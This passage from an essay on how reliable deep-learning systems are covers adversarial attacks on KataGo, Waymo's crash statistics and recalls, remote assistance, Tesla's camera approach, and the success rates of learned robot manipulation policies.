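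The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers and lost mainly to new ones. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Learning to resist a known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to practise on took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could eventually make a Go program robust. Their newest target was a network from May 2024, so these win rates don't measure how today's programs would do.

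### Missing concepts and human illusions

Tseng and colleagues argue that the best Go programs fail to represent a shape, the ring, that amateurs learn easily. Their best evidence is that KataGo's practice on some rings didn't carry over to others. People find the different versions about equally easy to defend against, and an experienced player can quickly explain the defense to a novice. If KataGo had learned the general rule that people use, the size of the ring should hardly have mattered. Its average strength therefore doesn't show that it learned the game the way people do.

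Defenders of deep learning point out that people have illusions too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly, and a 2023 study in which small changes designed using a protected network fooled people even when they had more time. We don't know how many such weaknesses people have, because no attacker has been able to test pictures repeatedly on an unchanging copy of a person.

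This is a good reply to the claim that a single gross error proves a lack of understanding. But a person who lost three games to the same ring would start avoiding it, while KataGo's weights stay fixed until its developers retrain it. In a car, that difference could matter more than the number of illusions.

### When an attack predicts ordinary failures

Another common reply is that natural conditions such as fog aren't designed to make a car miss a pedestrian, as an attack would be. How reassuring this is depends partly on how strong an attack has to be to cause a failure.

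For the linear classifier, a full-strength attack moves the score 55 times as far as random noise of the same strength typically does. If it takes the full attack to change the answer, the noise will practically never change it. If a tenth of the attack's strength is enough, the noise has to move the score only 5.5 times as far as it typically does, which happens about 15 times in a billion. If a twentieth is enough, the noise changes the answer about 3 times in 1,000. So when a very small attack can change the answer, ordinary noise may sometimes change it too.

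A photograph with a million pixels has about three million numbers, so an attack on it can be about 1,700 times as effective as random noise. We can therefore learn even less about random noise from attacks on large pictures. But glare, fog and odd camera angles change many pixels together and can do more damage than independent noise of the same strength.

KataGo's flaw doesn't depend on a precise pattern, since a person can set it up by hand. It stayed hidden because ordinary opponents had no reason to play the moves that expose it. A similar flaw would matter on the road if everyday life produced the trigger. Suppose an attacker discovers that a car's pedestrian detector misses anyone carrying a large sheet of cardboard. People moving house carry cardboard too, so the car would sometimes fail without an attacker. Engineers can search their recordings to find out how often this happens.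 If the trigger turns up at one junction in 10,000 and the car fails every time, the car can't handle more than 99.99% of junctions correctly until they fix it. At one junction in a billion, the flaw would hardly affect the average.

A car's planning software can also find a neural network's flaws without anyone intending it. Suppose the planner compares 10,000 possible paths and picks the one that the network rates safest. If each path independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous but getting the top rating, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. The planner may well choose that path, so these errors can be common among the paths the car takes even though they are rare among all the paths it compares.

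Other people also adapt to a machine's behaviour. Cars in the same fleet usually run the same network, so anyone who finds a flaw in one car can use it against all of them. Attacks can also work on different systems, though often less well. Without further training, the attacker that Wang and colleagues built to beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. If a video shows people how to make a driverless car brake for no reason, a situation that used to occur once in a billion junctions may occur every day. The car's record from before the video would no longer predict how often it fails.

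## How close to full reliability are driverless cars?

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best available test of how far a system built around deep learning can get in perception and control. They drive millions of miles a week, and the company has to report their crashes. They injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed freeway lanes, in some cases after Waymo had announced a fix.

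### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its safety page compares the number of crashes on those miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash a Waymo car was in, whoever caused it.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
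|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, against one per 265,000 for human drivers. Measured per mile, that is 6.2 nines of reliability against 5.4. For serious injuries the gap is about 1.3 nines, but that figure is based on only three crashes, so chance could have affected it a lot. Even at the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval for that count, Waymo's cars would have about 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

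Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of its total, where human drivers would have had 169. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the back of the Waymo. If half of Waymo's injury crashes are outside its control, perfect driving would only halve the total, a gain of 0.3 nines.

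### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers build the human figures in four steps.

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A fleet's record resembles a driver's, so the second figure is the fair comparison.
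3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes.
4. They raise the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.

Without the last step, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't include such a correction, so they may understate the reduction.

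The percentages also depend heavily on how often human drivers crash in each city. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Peer review covers the method and part of the data. Waymo employees wrote the latest reviewed paper that the company lists (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. Waymo calculates the newer figures itself with the same methods and publishes the underlying crash lists so that others can check the figures. Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, praised the consistency of the results across cities in a comment in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

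The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how Waymo compares with human drivers on them. If Waymo's total includes any freeway miles, they make the comparison slightly too favorable to Waymo, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

The average human driver may be a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars without automatic brakes. Waymo acknowledges that it has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers and so can't calculate their crash rate. It also can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Accounting for these factors could shrink the gap but is unlikely to close it. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the benchmark, so careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average crash rate to match it. Deaths are too rare for 271 million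 miles to settle the comparison for fatal crashes.

The figures also cover many versions of the software, and the newest has driven only a small part of the total. More importantly, they count only crashes, so they leave out errors such as speeding through a closed lane without hitting anyone.

### Stopped school buses

Recall filings fill some of that gap. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, even if a software update has already fixed it. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counted six Waymo recalls by June 2026, and two more followed in November.

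An earlier recall fixed a failure of perception in Waymo's cars. Between 2022 and 2024, the cars had at least seven low-speed crashes into barriers such as chains and gates because the software sometimes failed to detect them, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo updated every car by the end of 2024, and none of its later recalls concerns such barriers.

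School buses proved harder. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, but a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

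The car had detected the bus and stopped for it, so the failure was one of judgement. The feature had caused no such trouble until engineers updated another part of the software, so a car can become less reliable in one situation while engineers are improving it in another.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. By then police had issued 12 citations for illegally passing school buses, though there had been no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

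The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, described one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

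In this case the car was right to stop and to be unsure, and the person supposed to catch its mistakes made the error. The November fix had dealt with a different cause. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that fix was adequate, since most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that its cars had received no school-bus citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but police don't see every violation.

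### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going, Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

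This was another failure of judgement. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but a car that can't tell how deep the water is needs to stop. The filing doesn't show whether a neural network or a hand-written rule made the choice.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Its immediate remedy was to change their maps and tighten the weather limits on their service to keep them away from fast roads that might flood, which didn't make the cars stop for floodwater. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. In its reply to the recall filing, NHTSA told Waymo that the company still had to describe the final remedy.

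### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times that Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane on 18 May. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger said that his car sped up among the warning lights and that he thought he was going to die.

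Waymo attributed the defect to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a failure of perception and the second a failure of judgement, but the filing doesn't break down the incidents by cause.

Thirteen cars made the mistake, but on only three dates, because cars running the same software tend to respond to the same closure in the same way. The incidents are also, then, closer to three events than to thirteen as evidence of how often the software fails, though all thirteen count when assessing the risk to road workers.

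In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and updated them to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to get round Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department as calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept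 entering zones where people were working.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless cars. At the end of November it was still working on a fix. Waymo had described the cause only as "unusual circumstances", so it is unclear whether the June repair failed or the cars encountered a kind of closure that the repair didn't cover.

Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the eleven autumn incidents, but this is weak reassurance. Even if each incident had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did.

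### The officer behind the traffic

The second recall of November 2026 followed a crash on 8 May. A police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA (2026) appears to describe the same collision, in Austin. It lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries.

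The failure seems to have been one of memory. The car had detected the signal and interpreted it correctly, but the order stopped affecting its behaviour once the officer was out of sight. This error is irreducible for a policy that chooses each action only from the current camera image, because the order appears only in earlier images. Waymo's software does track objects over time, so it more likely tracked the wrong thing or dropped the order too soon. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

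In three of these four problems, the cars had recognised what mattered. They had stopped for the bus, detected the water and obeyed the officer. Only the construction-zone problem clearly involved a failure to recognise something, and that was one of two causes. Better object recognition, the improvement deep learning has delivered most reliably, would therefore have prevented only some of these failures. Waymo's filings don't show how much of the faulty judgement was learned and how much was programmed, so they are poor evidence about the limits of neural networks.

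Cautious driving can sometimes prevent a collision even when the error in perception is irreducible. According to NHTSA, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in January 2026, causing minor injuries. No camera on the car could have seen the child through the SUV, but a driver can anticipate a hidden child and slow down, particularly when children are arriving at school. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough.

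### Maps, limits and people on call

Waymo's cars drive only within an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places in which they are allowed to run. California's regulators approved a larger domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025. The company also gives its cars detailed maps, so it can route them around a street it knows to be closed or likely to flood.

The fastest way to reduce failures is to restrict where and when the cars drive. Waymo did this for floods in April and for freeways in May and again in November. Such restrictions protect people immediately, but they can also make a system look more capable than it is. If a tenth of a fleet's miles are on freeways and produce half of its failures, taking the cars off freeways cuts failures per mile by 44% without improving how they drive.

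Maps help most with planned disruptions and are much less useful when police improvise a roadblock. The closures in Phoenix were scheduled in advance, so the June repair included better ways of finding out about them.

Remote assistance agents only advise, and the car keeps control of the driving. Their benefit depends on whether the car knows that it needs help:

failure rate = u + a × r

Here u is the share of situations in which the car makes an error it doesn't detect, a is the share in which it requests help, and r is the agents' error rate. Suppose u is 1 in 100,000, a is 1 in 1,000, and r is 1 in 100. The total is then two failures in 100,000 situations, one from the car and one from the agents. Perfect agents would only halve the failure rate, because the car doesn't request help with errors it doesn't detect.

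The incident with the bus in Austin was a failure of the second kind, a × r. The filings on floods and construction zones mention no request for help before the cars entered these areas, which suggests failures of the first kind. As part of the June repair, Waymo made more help available to cars already in a construction zone.

Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need it at once, and hundreds of stopped cars can block the streets that fire engines need. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that Waymo cars blocked intersections in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights. At the peak of the outage, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars.

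In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that driverless car companies had moved people out of sight more than they had removed the driver. He admitted that he didn't know how Waymo worked, and comparing remote agents to drivers goes too far if the agents mostly answer occasional questions.

### Tesla's cameras

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras. People drive with their eyes, so cameras should in principle be enough. They are also cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, which gives the company recordings from millions of vehicles. But a network has to work out distances from the images, and the car has no other kind of sensor to fall back on when glare or fog spoils them.

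Crash rates could in principle show which approach works better, but the published ones measure different things. Tesla's figures for miles between crashes mostly come from a system that its customers supervise, while Waymo's come from cars with nobody in the driver's seat. If a supervised system makes a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100, the car crashes once in 5 million miles. That would be an excellent record, but without the driver the same system would crash every 50,000 miles, which would be terrible for a driverless taxi. Tesla owners also use their system on freeways, which Waymo's benchmark leaves out.

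Tesla's own taxi service is a closer match. It began in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the system. One press estimate based on federal data was that the taxis crashed three times as often as human drivers, even with these monitors. Such estimates can greatly exaggerate the danger. Operators of driverless cars have to report any contact that causes damage, whereas people don't report 60% of the crashes that damage only property, by the federal estimate that Waymo cites. Ignoring those unreported crashes makes a fleet look 2.5 times as dangerous as it is. Police-reported crashes also involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each human crash once, rather than once per vehicle, exaggerates the difference further. With both mistakes, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers could seem 4.5 times as dangerous.

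Tesla's self-driving technology has also drawn a federal investigation based on 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that NHTSA also opened an investigation of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, one day after its launch in Austin. These investigations don't show how often Tesla's cars crash. Tesla has not shown safety comparable to Waymo's over a similar driverless mileage, but this doesn't prove that cameras are the reason, because Waymo has also had years longer to find and fix its failures.

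### How fast the distance between failures grows

The trend over time may be more informative than any single rate. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, included driving in its 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* METR estimated from Tesla drivers' reports that the distance the car went before a person took over was doubling about every 20 months.

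At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years. Karpathy roughly recalls two or three nines in five years at Tesla, which implies progress two or three times as fast. METR's figure depends on volunteers, who choose their own routes and take over for different reasons. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have been fine, so the distance between takeovers can grow simply because drivers come to trust the car more. Even if METR's trend is right, it describes a supervised system from one company and can't be extended to Waymo.

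Waymo's published figures show a slower change, but they are totals since the service began, which obscures recent progress. BGR quoted earlier company data showing 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious ones than human drivers. By June 2026, those reductions were 82% and 95%. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Between March and June 2026, Waymo added about 51 million miles, on which human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes. Waymo's figures imply a total of about three serious crashes both before and after that period, so it may have had none during it. But Waymo can't classify a crash as serious without a police report, and those can arrive late.

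None of these series measures how far Waymo's cars drive between the failures described in the recall filings. Nobody can calculate this unless Waymo publishes how many stopped school buses its cars pass correctly or how many freeway closures they avoid.

### Ordinary repair or new failures as the domain grows?

Waymo describes recalls as a normal part of improving a product. A spokesperson called them "standard steps" as the company moved into more complex driving environments, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. On this view, engineers find and correct the fault behind each failure, and the cars are already safer than human drivers.

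The growing number of incidents is consistent with this. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, and by June 2026 it was over four million. That is more than four times as far as Waymo estimates a person drives in a lifetime, so something that happens to a driver once in a lifetime will happen to a Waymo about four times a week. If the cars fail as often per mile as before, doubling the mileage doubles the number of strange incidents.

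The alternative reading is that the cars handle ordinary driving well but keep failing at the unexpected, so every extension of the service brings new failures. Hogan makes this criticism in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Freeways are the clearest example. Waymo's cars had a strong record on city streets but weren't prepared for lane closures at freeway speed, which the company discovered while carrying passengers.

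Both readings can be right, because driverless cars can become safer for each passenger while giving the regulator more to investigate. In Hutter's long-tail model, with a moderately heavy tail (b = 2), quadrupling the total mileage halves the chance that the next mile brings a new situation. If the weekly mileage has also quadrupled, the fleet meets twice as many new situations per week.

The strongest evidence for a deeper problem is therefore that some failures recurred after a fix. Waymo's cars passed school buses again after the fix of November 2025, and entered closed lanes again after the fix of June 2026. A fleet that was only working through the long tail would meet new kinds of trouble without repeating old ones. The repeated failures suggest that engineers corrected the particular scenes they had studied, or one cause of several, and that the cars didn't learn the general rule.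 Waymo's cars apparently couldn't reliably apply "stay out of lanes that someone has closed" to cones, barriers or a row of police cars, as people can.

Failures that return after a fix still don't prove that the method has reached its limit. The fix for chains and gates seems to have held, and the one for hand signals is too recent to judge. The absence of school-bus citations since March may mean that a later fix worked after the first one failed. A second fix is often better than the first because engineers have more examples by then.

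On city streets, ordinary repair is the better explanation so far. Waymo has kept its injury rate there far below the human one while growing quickly and entering new cities, and its known mistakes have rarely hurt anyone. It has no comparable record on freeways, and its main remedy in November was to stop driving on them. If the cars return and stay out of closed lanes for many more miles than they did between June and October, the June repair was simply inadequate. If they avoid cones but drive into closures marked differently, engineers are still correcting one scene at a time, and each additional nine of reliability will depend on how many such scenes are left.

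## How close to full reliability are robots that handle objects?

Handling objects, which roboticists call manipulation, is in some ways harder to learn than driving, because a robot that loads a dishwasher has to touch things constantly and each touch moves them, while a car normally touches only the road. A dropped plate does much less harm than a crash, though. By late 2026 the best learned policies succeeded on 90% to 99% of attempts at tasks they had practised and 60% to 80% at many tasks they had not, which together span about half a nine to two nines of reliability.

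### Contact and cloth

An error of a few millimetres hardly matters while a gripper moves through the air, but when it closes on a cup, the same error can make the cup tip over or slide across the table instead of lifting. A network that has learned a smooth mapping from images to movements will need many examples near the thresholds between these outcomes. The camera is also least useful there, because the gripper blocks its view and an image doesn't show how heavy or slippery an object is.

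Soft objects add another difficulty. Six numbers describe where a rigid box is and which way it faces. A shirt can bend anywhere, so describing its shape takes thousands of numbers.

A robot can move an object that blocks its view, as Sünderhauf and colleagues point out. Missing a cup hidden behind a cereal box is an irreducible error for a program that labels a single photograph, but a robot can lift the box. A robot can also try again after a failed grasp, which a car can't do after a crash.

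### How small errors add up

Robot arms struggle with long tasks, as the Stanford Cart did with long journeys. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't retry will complete a task of 50 independent steps only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

But if the robot notices every failed step and can repeat it once, only one step in 10,000 fails for good, and the task succeeds 99.5% of the time. If half of the failures can't be undone, as when the robot smashes an egg, the success rate drops to about 78%. So noticing mistakes and recovering from them can improve reliability more than making somewhat fewer mistakes.

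The steps in a real task aren't independent, though. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), explains that a chain of individually reliable skills often fails because one step can make a later one impossible. A robot may succeed in putting a mug down but leave its handle against the wall, where the next skill can't grasp it.

Policies that learn by copying people can also drift, as NVIDIA's simulated cars did, into states that no demonstration contains, where the next error is likely to be larger. Suppose that at each of T decisions the policy has a small probability ε of slipping into such a state, and that it does everything wrong from then on. A slip at decision t spoils the remaining T − t decisions, so the expected number of wrong decisions is about

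ε × T² / 2

If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, it would make only ε × T wrong decisions on average. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1 wrong decisions, compared with 5 if it doesn't recover. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first number but quadruples the second. The usual remedy is to let the policy act, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and add the recovery to the training data.

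### A Rubik's cube and a racing drone

Two well-known successes avoided most of these problems by keeping the task narrow and simulating it well.

In 2019 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network only had to move the fingers. The network trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, while the engineers randomly varied properties such as friction and the size of the cube so that the real hand would look like one more variation. The real hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. If all turns are equally hard and independent, that means it succeeded at 94% to 97% of them. The result was remarkable for such a complicated hand, but the small chance of failure on each turn added up over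 a whole solve.

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, did better. In 2023 it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a course of seven gates. The researchers used a short period of real flight to correct the simulator's errors, then trained the drone's policy in simulation for less than an hour on a desktop computer. A drone in flight touches only air, which is much easier to simulate than cloth. The course was also fixed, so the policy had few situations to handle.

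Even so, Swift lost eight races by hitting a gate or its opponent. It finished about two thirds of its races without such a crash, which is half a nine of reliability. Human pilots crash too, so Swift could beat them with far less reliability than anyone would accept from a kitchen robot.

### How vision-language-action models learn

Nobody can build an accurate simulator for every kitchen, so most companies that want a general-purpose robot now train vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into a movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco.

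Training starts with a network that has already learned from pictures and text, many of them from the internet. π0.7 uses Google's Gemma 3, which has four billion weights. This network can already tell a sock from a sponge, so it doesn't have to learn that from the robot data. The engineers attach a smaller network, called the action expert, which has 860 million weights and produces the movements.

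Next comes imitation. People operate robots remotely through many tasks, and training looks for the weights θ that achieve

max over θ of average log P(the operator's next movements | recent images, joint positions, instruction)

Often, several movements would work. An operator may grasp a cup from the left or the right, and a network that averaged the two movements would knock the cup over. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them in five rounds, so different starting numbers can lead to different but complete movements.

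π0.7 plans 50 small movements at once, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the model looks again and makes a new plan. In 200 seconds, this adds up to somewhere between 400 and 670 decisions. A policy that completes a 200-second task 90% of the time therefore makes only about two fatal mistakes per 10,000 decisions. It may make many more that it puts right.

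The last stage is practice. Imitation can't make a policy much better than its demonstrations, so Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, added reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as a very large number.
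3. The training program uses these estimates to judge each action. If 400 steps remained before a 50-step movement and 300 remain after it, the movement gained 50 steps. If the robot dropped the cup and 700 now remain, it lost 350.
4. The policy then trains on everything, good and bad, with each action labelled "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its gain exceeds a threshold. The human corrections always count as positive.
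5. When the robot is working, the engineers set the label to "positive", and the policy produces the kind of action that went with it.

This procedure turns failures into useful data. π0.7 extends the idea by training on whole attempts labelled with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model to fold laundry, adding poorer demonstrations could make it worse without these labels, but with the labels it kept improving as they added more.

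### Toyota's blind tests

Selective filming can easily make a robot look reliable. Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) took unusual care to avoid this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team trained a "large behavior model", the institute's name for a policy that learns many tasks at once, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then compared it with policies that had each learned only one task.

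The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The trials ran in random order, and the person running each one didn't know which policy was in control. An image overlaid on the camera view helped that person put every object back in the same place for each policy. Other people checked part of the scoring and disagreed about success in 2.3% of the cases.

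Broad training helped when the model also got some extra training on the task at hand. For setting a breakfast table, a broadly trained model with 15% of the task's demonstrations beat a single-task policy that had all of them but never finished the job. On 16 familiar tasks in simulation, the broadly trained model was clearly better than single-task policies on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when the researchers changed the conditions. Without the extra training, it did no better overall than the single-task policies. The team later found an error in how they had prepared its data, which may have held it back.

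These trials can't show how reliable robots could become, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time. That is a sensible way to compare methods, but it means Toyota's success rates can't be compared with those of the companies below.

In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the extra training made the model worse, and it succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. Strangely, this freezing disappeared when the researchers changed the conditions in a way that should have made the task harder.

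Even 50 trials per condition are too few to show high reliability. A policy that succeeds 50 times out of 50 could have a true failure rate of nearly 6%. To show 99.9% reliability with the usual 95% confidence, a robot would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 200 seconds each, those would take about a week of nonstop work.

### Espresso, boxes and laundry

Physical Intelligence has run its robots for longer. Amin and colleagues report that robots running π∗0.6 made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. In timed tests, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the most varied laundry. To succeed at the espresso task, a robot had to make a double espresso within 200 seconds without spilling coffee or dropping anything important. Most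 failures in the box task came from running out of time, which is much less serious than crushing a box.

The robot made espresso for 13 hours, which is evidence that it can run for a long time but not that it made no errors. At 200 seconds a cup, it would make about 230 cups in that time, and with a 95% success rate about a dozen would go wrong.

Practice on the robot roughly halved the failure rate on the espresso task and on varied laundry. In a separate test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a position that often made the policy fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that a modest amount of practice can remove a known fault.

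Learning from failures gets harder as the robot improves, however, because there are fewer of them. At a 90% success rate, 600 attempts include about 60 failures. At 99% they include about six, and at 99.9% most batches of 600 would include one or none. If the policy needs the same number of failures at each stage, each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much practice as the one before. A single robot could practice enough to gain one or two more nines, and a large fleet that shares its data could gain more.

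Generalist, another start-up, reported the highest average success rate of 2026. *Il robot che ha piegato 200 scatole di fila senza sbagliare una* (Bai, 2026) reports that the company's model GEN-1 averaged 99% across its test tasks after training on about an hour of robot data for each. The company's previous model averaged 64%, and a network without any earlier training averaged 19%. Before using any robot data, Generalist had trained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of data from devices worn by people doing everyday activities.

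The company also showed GEN-1 folding more than 200 boxes in a row without help. A robot that folds 99% of boxes successfully would have a 13% chance of doing that, and one that folds 99.9% would have an 82% chance. So GEN-1 was probably better at folding boxes than its average suggests, unless Generalist picked its best run. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes the tasks behind the 99% figure as simple.

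| System | Tasks | Success rate | Longest run reported | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's large behavior models (2025) | Hard table-top tasks, 50 attempts per condition | Tests designed for about 50% | – | The institute, in blind trials |
| π∗0.6 (November 2025) | Laundry, espresso, boxes | Over 90%, except on varied laundry | 13 hours of espresso | The company |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Simple tasks, about an hour of robot data each | 99% on average | Over 200 boxes in a row | The company |
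| π0.7 (April 2026) | Practised tasks | Often over 90% | – | The company |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | New tasks, or new pairings of task and robot | 60–80% | – | The company |

No outside body has tested these systems against one another. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) points out that robotics has no widely accepted benchmark, so it is hard to check a company's claims. Waymo's crash record has gaps, but it is much better evidence because the company has to report crashes to a regulator.

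Customers may eventually provide a better check. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence invited other companies to train its models on their own data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). One early partner in Utah uses a model to run a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. Another partner, after four days of work, had its robot smoothing the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly. Physical Intelligence published videos of these jobs but no success rates. Most of the robots got their instructions over the internet, and some had connection trouble, which more training won't fix.

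As with driverless cars, the whole system can be more reliable than its neural network. Agia built a monitor that compares each plan with the one before it. Since consecutive plans overlap in time, a sudden difference between them suggests that the policy is behaving erratically. A separate vision-language model watches for robots that act consistently but make no progress. Together they caught over 97% of failures in his experiments. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time and a person fixes every failure that the monitor catches, only about 0.3% of tasks end badly. But that person has to step in on nearly one task in ten, and some warnings will come too late to prevent damage.

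### Unfamiliar homes

A factory can keep a robot's objects and surroundings the same all year, but a home robot has to work in kitchens it has never seen. For unfamiliar settings like these, the most useful evidence is how success rates rise with the variety of the training data.

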